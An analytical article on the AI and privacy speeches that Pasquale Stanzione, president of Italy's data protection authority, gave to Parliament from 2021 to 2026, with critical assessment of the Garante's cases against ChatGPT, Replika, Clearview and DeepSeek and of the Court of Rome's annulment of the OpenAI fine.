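# Pasquale Stanzione's annual report speeches to Parliament on AI and privacy, 2021–2025

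## The speeches, the speaker and the authority

Pasquale Stanzione, an Italian scholar of private law, has chaired Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, since 2020. Every July he presents the authority's annual report to Parliament with a speech about technology, power and rights. He gave five speeches between July 2021 and July 2025 and another on 2 July 2026. In the first, he spoke mainly about the pandemic and the large online platforms, and artificial intelligence was a minor subject, but by 2024 he was opening with it.

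### What the Garante can do

The Garante is independent of the government. Each chamber of Parliament elects two of the four members of the authority's board, the Collegio, for a single seven-year term, and the members choose their own president. In his first speech, *Tecnica, protezione dei dati e nuove vulnerabilità*, Stanzione (2021) spoke of "the high office received from Parliament", so he was in part accounting to the people who had appointed the board. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2023* (2024), a press summary, listed four members, but Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) lists three: Stanzione, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni and Agostino Ghiglia. Their term ends in 2027, and ADVANT Nctm's *2025 annual report of the Italian Data Protection Authority* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the July 2026 presentation as probably this board's last.

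The authority investigates, issues orders, imposes fines and gives advice. Its investigations often start from a complaint or a tip. In 2025, according to Garante Privacy, it responded to 4,288 complaints and 145,846 reports and carried out 130 inspections, some with a special unit of the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police. If the board finds a breach, it can warn an organisation, order it to change its practice, or forbid it to use the data. An urgent ban takes effect at once. Amazon Italia Logistica received one in 2025, covering data on more than 1,800 workers at its site in Passo Corese, near Rome. The company had systematically gathered information on their health, union activity and family life, and kept these records for up to ten years after the workers left.

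Of the Garante's powers, fining gets the most press coverage. It collected more than 37 million euro in fines in 2025. *Privacy watchdog*, by Carli and Gagliardi in the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, reported that it collected just over 24 million in 2024, and that one telemarketing case brought a fine of over six million. Companies can challenge the board's decisions in court. The Garante cannot prosecute, so it refers suspected crimes to the judicial authorities, which it did 65 times in 2025 and 16 times in 2024.

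The Garante advises the government through written opinions on draft laws and regulations, and Parliament through committee hearings. Ministers have to ask for an opinion on measures that affect personal data, but they do not have to follow it. In his second speech, *Relazione sull'attività svolta dal Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, Stanzione (2022) said that opinions and hearings had risen by about 50 percent over the previous year, and that some went beyond the consultations the law requires. His example was the Covid certificate, the "green pass". After the Garante's advice, someone checking a pass could confirm that it was valid without learning whether the holder had been vaccinated, had recovered or had tested negative. A year earlier, he had complained that the authorities had not always sought the Garante's contribution on vaccination policy at the right stage.

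In July 2026, the Garante used both channels to comment on a draft decree adapting Italian law to the EU's AI regulation. Its board adopted a formal opinion, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (Garante Privacy, 2026), on 14 July. Its president, Stanzione, also spoke about the draft at a hearing before two committees of the Chamber of Deputies, which he began by thanking them for wanting the Garante's perspective (*Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, 2026).

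### The report and the speech

Article 154(1)(e) of Italy's privacy code, a legislative decree of 30 June 2003, requires the Garante to send Parliament and the government a report on its work each year. Both chambers cite this clause on the cover of the printed report. The law does not require a speech, which is a custom Stanzione inherited. His predecessor, Soro, gave one on 7 May 2019 in the Sala della Regina, a hall of the Chamber of Deputies (Soro, 2019, *Relazione annuale 2018 del Presidente dell'Autorità Garante*).

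Italians use the word *relazione* for both the annual report and the speech, but the two have little in common. The volume on 2024, Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2024* (2025), has 26 chapters and a statistical part that starts on page 253. It covers the year sector by sector, including debt collection and disputes in apartment blocks. Its chapter on AI takes up four pages, though AI also comes up under health care, online services and elsewhere. In the speech, Stanzione builds an argument around a handful of cases and draws on philosophers and novelists. The 2024 speech cites Nietzsche, Pirandello and the political theorist Norberto Bobbio. Vita wrote in *Garante privacy ovvero la tragedia della solitudine digitale* that the 2023 speech went well beyond a balance sheet of the year's activity.

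That freedom makes the speeches the better guide to how Stanzione thinks, but less useful for learning what the Garante did. He also switches between "I" and "we". The board collectively made the decisions he recounts, but the philosophy he adds appears under his name alone.

Each speech carries the year of the activity it covers, so the "Relazione 2022" dates from July 2023.

| Date | Chamber | Title | Activity covered | Main occasion |
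|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2021 | Chamber of Deputies | *Tecnica, protezione dei dati e nuove vulnerabilità* (Technology, data protection and new vulnerabilities) | 2020 | The pandemic; the board's first year |
| July 2022 (communicated to the Senate's presidency on 8 July) | Senate | *Umanesimo digitale e protezione dei dati* (Digital humanism and data protection) | 2021 | The war in Ukraine; the EU's draft digital laws |
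| 6 July 2023 | Chamber of Deputies | *Il potere dell'innovazione e la solitudine digitale* (The power of innovation and digital solitude) | 2022 | ChatGPT; the AI Act in negotiation |
| 3 July 2024 | Chamber of Deputies | *Regolare il futuro* (Regulating the future) | 2023 | Approval of the AI Act |
| July 2025 (by the 16th) | Chamber of Deputies | – | 2024 | Platform power; the dangers of AI for minors |
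| 2 July 2026 | Chamber of Deputies | – | 2025 | AI as an instrument of state power |

The July 2025 speech is the hardest to identify. ADVANT Nctm's *2024 Annual Report of the Italian Data Protection Authority to Parliament* (2025), a note dated 16 July, places the presentation at the Chamber of Deputies, and Carli and Gagliardi quote several passages, but neither gives its title. The 2026 event is easier to identify because there is a recording of it, Radio Radicale's *Presentazione della relazione dell'Autorità Garante per la protezione dei dati personali 2025* (2026).

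### Two European laws and a new kind of software

Most of what Stanzione says about AI rests on the GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation, which has applied since May 2018. It covers nearly everything an organisation might do with personal data, from collecting it to deleting it. Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified. The organisation must have a legal ground for using the data, such as the person's consent or a contract, tell people what it is doing, keep the data accurate and take no more than it needs. People can ask to see their data and have errors corrected, and they have some protection against important decisions that a machine alone makes about them. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach 20 million euro or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

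Stanzione treats the GDPR as a law that allows the use of data. In 2022 he reminded the Senate that its full title covers the "free movement" of data as well as the protection of persons. He said data have to circulate for economic purposes and for purposes of solidarity, such as research.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted on 13 June 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright, including social scoring, in which an authority or a company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for a low score. Systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan count as high-risk, and their makers must test them, document them and allow for human oversight. Most other uses face light duties or none. Stanzione (2023), in *Il potere dell'innovazione e la solitudine digitale*, admired this design while it was still a draft, because Europe was regulating "not the technology, but its various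 uses", and such rules should take longer to become outdated. The final text fits his description less well because lawmakers added duties for the makers of general-purpose models, regardless of how the models are used. He also told the Chamber that the ban extended to facial recognition in public places, but the adopted version lets police use it live in some serious cases.

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound, and ChatGPT is the best-known example. Developers train a model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, on a vast collection of examples until it can produce plausible new ones. Personal data are involved at several points. The examples often come from web scraping, the automated mass collection of web pages, which contain people's names, photographs and opinions. Users also type in personal details, sometimes about their health or marriages, and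 the company may store what they write. The system can generate statements about real people, some of them false. When a bank or public office uses AI to assess someone, it is also using that person's data.

In *Relazione sull'attività svolta dal Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, Stanzione (2024) explained why a privacy authority had been able to act on AI before any AI law applied. He called the processing of personal data, for training algorithms and for automated decisions, the "fulcrum" of artificial intelligence, and said data protection law already governed it and would continue to do so after the AI Act. He emphasized the duty of accuracy, saying that an algorithm trained on partly wrong data returns errors "in geometric proportion". This is an overstatement, since some errors cancel out in training, but his legal point doesn't depend on it. People are entitled to accurate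 data, and a tax office that profiles them from whatever it finds on the web will get some of them wrong.

The argument applies only where personal data are involved, so it does not cover a model trained on weather readings. Nor does it cover autonomous weapons, since the GDPR does not apply to national defence, though Stanzione gave them much of a section of the same speech, under the heading "The Oppenheimer moment". Lawyers also still disagree about when a finished model itself contains personal data, as opposed to having learned from them. Stanzione used the speeches both to discuss many subjects outside his office's authority and to ask for more authority. In 2024 he repeated his case for making the Garante Italy's supervisor under the AI Act.

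### How AI moved to the front

When Stanzione gave his speech in July 2021, the European Commission's proposal for an AI law was less than three months old. He mentioned it as the latest in a series of European digital measures, between a passage on people exchanging their data for services and one on China's use of facial recognition. His main subjects were the health emergency and the platforms to which daily life had moved during the lockdowns.

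The war in Ukraine dominated the opening of the 2022 speech. The section on European law now began with the draft AI Act, which Stanzione called a piece of the EU's digital mosaic, "perhaps even the most relevant". But he soon moved on to the GDPR and the two laws on platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The title theme was digital humanism, his name for the view that law must keep technology in the service of people.

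OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Garante intervened against it the following spring. By the July 2023 speech, Stanzione was discussing AI throughout his passages on war, European law and brain implants. He also spoke at length about the metaverse, the immersive virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting. Writing the next day in *Intelligenza artificiale*, Razzante (2023) gave AI and the metaverse equal weight as threats to the development of people and societies. The worry about the metaverse did not last, and the opening pages of the 2024 speech present it as a convenient way to give prisoners medical appointments.

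That speech starts with AI and keeps returning to it. Stanzione named the G7's recent discussions, the Council of Europe's new convention on AI and the AI Act, and described 2023 as the year of AI's "mass diffusion". He said that about 65 percent of young people used AI for their homework, that one Italian company in four already used it in production, and that 60 percent of companies were expected to use it in hiring within a year. He gave no source for these figures, and they are best taken as a sign of how urgent the matter looked to him. He also devoted a long section to the digitisation of the courts.

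The following summer, the introduction to the volume on 2024 called it "perhaps inevitable − if not obvious" to say that AI ran through virtually every activity. Judging by the passages Carli and Gagliardi quote, the speech itself covered telemarketing and the private power of platforms as well as AI. Stanzione made a still larger claim for AI in July 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a news-agency dispatch from that morning, quotes him calling it the "new infrastructure of power" and the main ground of competition between states.

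Some of this growth reflects a change of label. In 2021 he used *caporalato digitale*, a phrase that refers to the illegal gangmasters who hire out farm labour in Italy, to describe the work of delivery riders and others who take their orders from an app. He presented this as an example of the power of platforms. In 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported, he used the same phrase for much the same kind of work, but as an example of what AI can do to workers.

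## Human-centred technology and the power of algorithms and platforms

Stanzione (2022), in *Umanesimo digitale e protezione dei dati*, never formally defined the digital humanism of his title. He used the phrase only near the end, where he called people's control over their data a precondition for other rights and for promoting digital humanism. He came closest to a definition when discussing the modernisation of the public administration, where he said that technology should serve people "and not vice versa" and that progress should be, above all, "progress in rights". He had made the point about technology in almost the same words in 2021.

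Stated so generally, the idea that technology should serve people rules out very little, because hardly anyone argues the opposite. Stanzione (2024) made it more definite in *Regolare il futuro* by rejecting two extremes as "both incorrect": technological solutionism, the belief that technical fixes can settle social and political problems, and neo-Luddism, a general hostility to new technology. He did not say who held either view. He argued that democratic institutions should govern technology and decide which of the things it makes possible should be allowed.

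In 2022, Stanzione told the Senate that innovation had to mean more than handing public functions over to computers, and that careless projects could deepen existing inequalities. He also wanted the state to use algorithms in social policy and watch for their distorting effects, "certainly not" to give up the benefits.

Stanzione opened the 2024 speech with examples of AI's promise and danger, two of which are inaccurate. He said AI was spreading so fast that in March 2023 a thousand "big tech" figures had signed an open letter suggesting a moratorium on its development. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks. It had over a thousand signatures when the press first reported it, and later more than 30,000. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, but so did many academics, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads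 of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. The signatories asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which is much narrower than a halt to AI development. Stanzione's description makes the letter sound like an admission by the large companies, though it was mostly a warning from people outside them.

He also said that AI might replace about 85 million jobs in the coming years and create 97 million. These figures come from a World Economic Forum report of October 2020, which forecast the effects of automation in general by 2025 and predates ChatGPT by two years. In 2023, the Forum had already published a newer forecast of a net loss, with 83 million jobs lost and 69 million created by 2027. He added that the International Monetary Fund was worried about inequality, a concern that does not depend on either forecast.

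### The case for legal limits

Stanzione never set out his case for limits as a formal argument. Pieced together from the speeches, it has four steps:

1. Technology widens what people can do without telling them what to do with it.
2. Companies that hold large amounts of personal data gain power over how people behave.
3. People cannot check that power just by giving or refusing consent.
4. Public law therefore has to set the limits.

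He supports these claims with examples, some of which fit better than others.

### Brains and weapons

Brain decoding is Stanzione's best example of a technology whose purpose is not built in. In 2023, he described a "semantic" decoder that combined brain scans with language models like those behind ChatGPT, and noted that the American regulator had allowed a company to test a brain chip intended to help some neurological patients communicate with a device by thought. A year later, he added that a device had decoded the neural signals of a patient with tetraplegia so that a robot could do what his limbs could not. He welcomed these medical uses but feared that the same ability would make thoughts readable, which he called the most illiberal and dangerous outcome possible. He therefore wanted "mental privacy" to be the first of the "neurorights", proposed legal protections of the brain and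 mind, arguing that freedom of conscience depends on having a private place to think.

Decoding a brain signal to move a robot and decoding one to find out what somebody believes involve related techniques, so someone has to draw the boundary between them on other grounds. Stanzione presented the robot case, from January 2024, as a first, but people with tetraplegia had controlled robotic arms through brain implants more than a decade earlier. The 2023 decoder worked only for volunteers who had spent many hours in the scanner, and they could defeat it by thinking about something else. Protecting mental privacy was therefore still mostly a precaution. That is no reason to put off legislating, but he did not say what a law should prohibit.

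In 2023, Stanzione worried about leaving the "tragic choices" of war to algorithms. In 2024, he spoke of an "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He described Lavender, a system used to identify targets in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, with a wide tolerance for civilian deaths. Citing sources in The Guardian, he linked the high number of civilians killed in Gaza to the indiscriminate use of AI. A person still made the final decision, but he thought this was a mere formality. He said people were right to see weapons that need no human decision as a new atomic bomb, because of their devastating effects and the lack of rules. He also gave a contrasting example from Gaza, where Mosab Ali was using AI as therapy for traumatised children.

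Lavender is weak evidence about autonomous weapons. By Stanzione's account, a person still approved the targets, and the tolerance for civilian deaths was presumably a human choice too. He did not mention that the Israeli army disputed the reporting and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the reporting is right, the case shows that human approval can become a formality when a machine proposes targets quickly, long before any weapon is fully autonomous.

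### The power of platforms

Stanzione uses "platform capitalism" to mean an economy in which large online platforms gain power by collecting and exploiting personal data. In 2021, he described this power as no longer only economic but also social and "even decisional". He also called the system "extractive", because platforms took data as if it belonged to nobody. Platforms track what people do, algorithms infer their preferences and inclinations, and advertisers or political campaigns tailor their messages accordingly. In 2022, drawing on the French philosopher Éric Sadin, he added that platforms also analyse people's reactions to content and can use them to influence what people do next.

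His most famous example was Donald Trump, whose accounts Facebook and Twitter suspended in January 2021. Stanzione took this to show that a private company had discretion over how much even a head of state could say. His point grew stronger in November 2022, when Twitter restored Trump's account weeks after Musk bought the company. But this power came from owning the channel Trump used to reach the public. Neither company needed anyone's personal data to close an account, so the case offers little evidence about data as a source of power.

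Stanzione wanted platforms to keep policing content so that the internet did not become lawless, but he wanted public authorities to have the final say over fundamental freedoms. This is hard to arrange because a platform that must remove unlawful posts first has to judge which posts are unlawful. He pointed to two partial solutions. After a platform blocked a political movement's page, a Rome court ruled that contracts between platforms and users are subject to special constraints because they affect fundamental rights. The Digital Services Act, then still a draft, would let users challenge a platform's decisions.

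Gig workers are a better example of the claim about data. In 2021 Stanzione spoke of the first strike "against the algorithm" and of workers whom some called the "digital invisibles". An app that assigns jobs and rates workers can direct their working day using data they produce on the job. In 2023 he said that employees had a right to know the main parameters of automated systems, including those that assess their performance. He warned of a digital version of Taylorism, the early twentieth-century method of timing and dictating a worker's every movement.

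Carli and Gagliardi reported that by 2025 Stanzione was speaking of the "otherwise unlimited private power of platforms". Without regulation, he said, society risked delegating to them "the definition of freedoms and the exercise of democracy". He cited a new EU regulation on political targeting, which gives data protection authorities a role in preventing profiling from distorting democratic debate. "Unlimited" is too strong, since courts and competition law constrained platforms before the recent EU laws did, as the Rome ruling shows. But "otherwise" marks a change from 2021, when he complained that platforms answered to no adequate system of responsibility and hoped for the kind of laws he was now defending.

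Stanzione said less about market power in the economist's sense. At a Senate hearing on a competition bill in September 2025, he said that data protection, antitrust and consumer law had deep implications for one another. A lack of serious competition, for example, makes users' consent less meaningful, because they cannot go elsewhere when they dislike a company's privacy terms.

### Consent and paying with data

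In the 2021 speech, Stanzione said targeted messages revealed how "disarmed" individuals were in the face of digital power. A little later he called a clearer awareness of the value of one's data "the only, effective bulwark" against the monetisation of privacy. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because the second makes the awareness of those same disarmed individuals the only defence.

Some of the conflict disappears because Stanzione was recommending awareness against one particular danger, people trading away their privacy, and not against platform power in general. Awareness also matters in law, and he cited an Italian ruling that people cannot validly consent to algorithmic processing unless they know the logic behind it. But awareness cannot be the "only" protection. In the same section of the speech, he said that privacy could not rest on whatever the parties agreed and needed effective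 protection in public law. Someone who understands what WhatsApp does with personal data may still have to use it because the school's parents' group does.

Consent also fails when people give it gladly. In 2022 Stanzione quoted the novelist Umberto Eco, who thought a privacy authority's most important task would be to make privacy seem precious to those who had "enthusiastically" given it up. Stanzione seems to think awareness is necessary but not enough, though he never quite settled how much to rely on it. In 2024, when discussing online violence, he called digital education indispensable, "much more than bans".

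His doubts about consent explain why he opposes exchanging data for services. In 2021 he said that people give up their data, and therefore their freedom, when they use apparently free services, and that accepting payment for consent could bring about a "refeudalisation" of social relations. In 2023, the Garante was investigating online newspapers that made readers choose between accepting profiling and paying, and he warned that privacy could become "a luxury for the few".

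This argument from inequality is the better one, because if privacy has a price, poorer people will more often go without it. Letting a newspaper record what one reads is not obviously a loss of freedom, let alone serfdom. Publishers can answer that they have to earn money somehow, and Stanzione offered them no alternative. He said only that there had to be a boundary between the data economy and the monetisation of privacy.

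In 2024 he could cite a European opinion on "consent or pay". EDPB's *Proteggere i dati personali in un'epoca di cambiamenti* (2025), a summary of its year, records that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, issued the opinion that April. According to Stanzione, large platforms could use the model only if they also offered a free equivalent alternative. The opinion is less absolute. In it, the Board found that a choice only between consenting and paying will not produce valid consent in most cases, and encouraged platforms to add a free version without behavioural advertising. The opinion also covers only large platforms, so it did not settle the question of the newspapers.

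### Algorithms that judge people

Stanzione ended his 2021 speech with the hope that democracy would not degenerate into "algocracy", or rule by algorithms. In 2024 he borrowed from the Pope the idea of tempering algocracy with "algorethics", an ethics for algorithms. He never said how much automated decision-making would amount to an algocracy. He worried about technology that is "predictive and therefore performative", meaning that its predictions help bring about what they predict. For example, if a bank's software predicts that a business will fail and the bank refuses it a loan, the business may fail for lack of money.

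Stanzione thought people accept algorithmic decisions partly because they believe machines are neutral. But an algorithm can absorb the prejudices its users hoped it would remove. He found this least tolerable in criminal justice, and cited American cases. In 2023, he explained that one cause is training data that under-represent a group, which distort the results for that group, and that the discrimination is hard to detect when the system is opaque.

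His main example was social scoring. In 2022 he reported that the Garante was looking into local authorities that rewarded citizens for "virtuous" behaviour, which they monitored or even profiled. In 2023 he added the Dutch system SyRI as proof that tools meant to bring benefits to disadvantaged people could deepen social divisions. SyRI fits that description badly, because the Dutch government built it to catch welfare fraud. It combined records from many public bodies to flag suspicious households, and officials used it in poorer neighbourhoods. A court in The Hague stopped it in 2020, mainly because it was too opaque to check. The judges saw a risk of discrimination but did not find that any had occurred.

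SyRI is the clearest argument for public law in any of the speeches. The government did not ask the people in its files for consent, so personal awareness could not have protected them, but the European Convention on Human Rights did. Because the power belonged to a state, the argument for limits cannot be only about platforms. Stanzione seems to accept this, since in 2022 he described vulnerable people as "naked" before the power of the state, the market and technology.

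### Europe, the United States and China

SyRI also complicates the speeches' recurring contrast between Europe, the United States and China. In Stanzione's account, Europe puts the person first, the United States leaves innovation largely to the market, and China combines computing power with state coercion. In 2021 he called the Chinese model "digital imperialism" and cited its social credit system and use of facial recognition to detect emotions. He criticised the United States by citing the Schrems II judgment of July 2020, in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' data to America because the data would not have equivalent protection there, especially from the security agencies. In 2024 he contrasted Europe with American deregulation and "Sino-Korean" authoritarianism, where "Korean" presumably refers to North Korea.

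The contrast describes declared principles better than practice. Europeans built SyRI, and Italian local authorities ran the reward schemes that the Garante was investigating. Stanzione himself said in 2022 that China was among the countries taking the GDPR as a model. A year later he said that the United States and the rest of the G7 intended to regulate AI. He credited this spread of European rules, the "Brussels effect", to Europe's foresight, and doubted that fear of fines had much to do with it. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term, gives more weight to the European market, which is too large for companies to leave. Her explanation is less flattering to Europe, but it fits better with what Stanzione says elsewhere about large companies' behaviour.

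### Whether rights slow innovation

Critics of the European approach say it makes innovation slower and more expensive. Compliance takes lawyers and paperwork, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, and developers elsewhere can train systems on data that Europeans may not use. There is some evidence for this. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists found in 2022 that the GDPR had driven about a third of apps out of Google's store, and that launches of new apps had halved.

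Stanzione argues that rights make innovation trustworthy, and that trust has practical value. In 2021 he asked the Chamber not to see the Garante as an obstacle to reform. His example was IO, the Italian government's app for public services, which had security flaws and collected too much data until talks with the Garante largely fixed these problems. In 2022 he called data protection "not a cost but a factor of competitiveness" for companies, citing an estimate that a ransomware attack could cost a firm 4.24 million dollars. In 2023 he said the ChatGPT case showed that dialogue with the authority could steer innovation without blocking it. Perhaps his best example, from 2024, is medical confidentiality, without which some patients would avoid diagnosis and treatment.

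In most of these cases, a service works badly if it is insecure or people do not trust it. They do not cover a company that profits from data its users hardly notice giving up. In Stanzione's own account of platform capitalism, companies became dominant in just this way, which would be hard to explain if respecting data rights were always profitable. It would be safer to argue that some limits are worth having even though they are costly.

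He came close to saying so in July 2026. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, he said that cognitive warfare, the attempt to win by manipulating what people believe, puts democracies at a disadvantage against autocracies, because democracies have to protect pluralism and cannot allow the algorithmic manipulation of information without betraying themselves. He had made a similar point about the pandemic in 2021, when he said that a democracy must always fight "with one hand behind its back". In 2026 he applied it to AI, and also described a race for technological independence and supremacy that reflected "a new idea of sovereignty".

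In 2021 Stanzione presented the state mainly as the remedy for the power of private companies, but in 2026 states are themselves competing for power through AI. A government that wants to win that competition has a reason to loosen the limits he asks it to set.

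## The authority's AI cases and the protection of children

Most of the companies in the AI cases that Stanzione has described to Parliament had no office in Italy, and several had none in the EU. The Garante could order them to stop using the data of people in Italy, but it had limited means to enforce its orders. In its best-known case, a court later ruled that the Garante had no power to decide the matter.

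### TikTok, Telegram and Clearview

In January 2021 a ten-year-old girl died in Palermo, reportedly while copying a choking game from TikTok. The Garante issued an urgent order forbidding TikTok to use the data of anyone in Italy whose age it could not establish. That July, Stanzione told the Chamber that the authority had first found TikTok's response insufficient and then accepted further commitments. TikTok made its Italian users enter their dates of birth again and within a few months removed more than 500,000 accounts that probably belonged to children under 13.

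A child could still get back onto TikTok by giving a false date of birth. Stanzione said a wider European examination was under way. It ended in September 2023, when the Irish authority fined TikTok 345 million euro over its treatment of children's data. The European Data Protection Board had serious doubts about the age checks but too little information to call them unlawful.

In the same speech, Stanzione described software that uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The Garante had opened an inquiry into Telegram, the messaging service, over such images. He warned that the more traces people leave online, the more they expose themselves to anyone who wants to hurt them. This is of limited use as advice, because a single school photograph is enough to make a fake nude.

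He also mentioned an inquiry into Clearview, an American company that had collected billions of photographs of faces from the web and sold police forces a tool for searching them. In early 2022 the Garante fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in Italy. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The GDPR does apply to foreign companies that monitor people in the EU, but the Garante has no power to collect the fine by seizing Clearview's assets in New York.

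### The orders against Replika and ChatGPT

Replika is a chatbot that its American maker, Luka, presented as a virtual friend. On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop using the data of people in Italy. The app did not check ages or block users who said they were minors, and some of its replies were sexually explicit. Luka's legal ground for using the data was its contract with the user, which a child cannot validly make under Italian law. Garante Privacy (2024) also cited the risk to emotionally fragile people of any age. In June 2023 the authority suspended the ban on condition that Luka improved its privacy notice and its age checks.

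The order against OpenAI followed on 30 March 2023. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no apparent legal basis for using it to train ChatGPT. It also said that ChatGPT made false statements about real people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages although its own terms excluded children under 13. Ten days before the order, a fault had let some users see the titles of other users' conversations.

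OpenAI responded by cutting off access from Italy. On 11 April the Garante listed the conditions for lifting the order, and on 28 April OpenAI restored access to ChatGPT. By then it had published a fuller privacy notice, let people in Europe object to the use of their data for training, and started asking new users in Italy for their date of birth. It agreed to delete false statements about people on request but said it had no technical means of correcting them.

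### Whether the Garante steered ChatGPT

In 2023, Stanzione cited the ChatGPT case as an example of steering innovation without blocking it. He said the Garante had turned generative AI in a direction "compatible with the protection of the person", and that the case had prompted a European task force.

Stanzione was right about the task force. The European Data Protection Board set it up on 13 April 2023, after its members discussed the Italian order, so that national authorities could exchange information and compare their approaches. The task force had no power to decide the case.

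The claim about steering is partly true. OpenAI made real changes within a month, and some of them benefited people outside Italy. But the Garante had questioned whether OpenAI could train a model on scraped personal data at all. It let the service reopen once OpenAI had named a legal ground for that training and given people a way to object, and OpenAI went on building its models in much the same way.

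It is harder to deny that the order blocked ChatGPT. The order restricted the use of data, and OpenAI chose to close the service, but the company had no obvious way to run ChatGPT in Italy without using Italians' data. A year later Garante Privacy itself wrote of an initial "block". Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the measure disproportionate at the time.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the four-week interruption affected programmers. Their first study, of about 8,000 programmers, found that output in Italy fell by half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools that hide a user's location. When they repeated the work with over 36,000 programmers, the results were mixed. Experienced programmers got less routine work done, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Neither result suggests lasting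 harm, though a longer interruption might have done more harm.

### The fines and the Court of Rome

The Garante took another year and a half to finish the case. In its decision of 2 November 2024, announced that December, it fined OpenAI 15 million euros. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described this as the first fine on generative AI under the GDPR. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), a law firm's note, adds that OpenAI had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante found that the company had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal ground, had not properly informed its users, and had failed to notify the authority of the March 2023 data breach.

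The Court of Rome overturned both penalties. It suspended the decision on 21 March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The fine had been on hold for almost four months when Stanzione presented his annual report for 2024 in July 2025. But Carli and Gagliardi described the investigation as concluded and did not mention the suspension.

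The court ruled only on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company operating across the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main European establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. It opened one in Ireland in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision.

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) points out that the court did not examine the alleged breaches, but argues that the practical result was as bad for the Garante as losing on the substance. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* concludes that the ruling exposed a structural weakness in European enforcement. A company can launch a product from outside the EU, then change its regulator by opening an office inside it during an investigation.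 The Garante can appeal further only to the Court of Cassation, on points of law.

The full title of the Cross-Border Data Forum article includes the count "One Fine, Zero Survivors", which leaves out Replika. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka five million euro because it had no valid legal ground and no age checks when the authority stepped in, and because its newer checks were still deficient. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, 158,000 euro. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that the company had been late to assess the risks of its service and to appoint a representative in the EU, and that there were weaknesses in its protection of minors and its age checks. A representative is only a point of contact and does not trigger the one-stop shop. Companies that stay out of Europe therefore remain exposed to the Garante's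 fines, but their fines are also the hardest for it to collect.

The ruling has limited bearing on Stanzione's 2023 claim. OpenAI made its changes in spring 2023 because of an urgent order, long before any fine, and the annulment of the fine did not undo them. However, the Garante failed to get a judgment on whether the training had been lawful.

### Sora, web scraping and DeepSeek

In 2024 Stanzione named ChatGPT, Replika and Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as systems on which the Garante had been able to "intervene". Its intervention on Sora consisted of asking OpenAI in March 2024, before Sora's public release, how the company had trained it, on what data, and whether it planned to offer it in Europe.

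Stanzione gave more weight to the Garante's guidance on web scraping, issued that May, which he said would help stop people's lives from becoming food for algorithms. It suggests that organisations publishing personal data online put the data behind a registration page, ban scraping in their terms of use, watch for unusual traffic and make access harder for bots. He spoke of duties, but the Garante left each organisation to decide which measures suited it. The measures may keep some data out of future training sets, but they do not affect data that developers have already collected, and they put the work on the sites rather than the companies doing the scraping.

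The authority was firmer with the government. It asked for a phrase to be deleted from a draft decree on tax settlements because it might have let officials assess taxpayers from scraped data.

The DeepSeek case began in January 2025. Millions of people had downloaded the Chinese chatbot within days, and the Garante ordered the two companies behind it to stop using Italian users' data. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, much as Clearview had. Neither Carli and Gagliardi nor L'Indipendente's *Sempre più adolescenti puntano ai rapporti parasociali con l'IA*, which quotes the July 2025 speech at length, mentions DeepSeek. The order fell outside the year that speech covered, although Stanzione had discussed ChatGPT in 2023 despite the same limit. The Garante listed the DeepSeek order first among the events of 2025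 in the summary it issued with the July 2026 speech.

### Digital solitude

Stanzione introduced the term "digital solitude" in 2023 to describe how a person faces digital power alone and almost defenceless. He said a person's greatest vulnerability in an unequal relationship with technology "is their solitude", especially for a child. He thought people often failed to notice this solitude because they mistook constant connection for company.

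Stanzione's first examples were two filmed beatings. In Naples, a group filmed themselves beating a twelve-year-old boy and posted the video. In Civitanova Marche, passers-by filmed a man being beaten to death. Stanzione saw people who had come to confuse life with its image, and who watched through a phone instead of helping. This may be part of the explanation, but bystanders failed to help long before they had phones, and a video can help the police find the attacker.

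He then gave the term a second meaning. In his account, recommendation algorithms work out what a user likes and supply more of it, enclosing the user in a "filter bubble" of agreeable content. He feared that this made people intolerant and politics more extreme, and quoted the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who blames the crisis of democracy on people no longer listening to one another. The evidence for this is weak. Amy Ross Arguedas and colleagues reviewed the research for Oxford's Reuters Institute in 2022 and found that few people live in politically closed online worlds, and that search engines and social media tend to make people's news slightly more varied.

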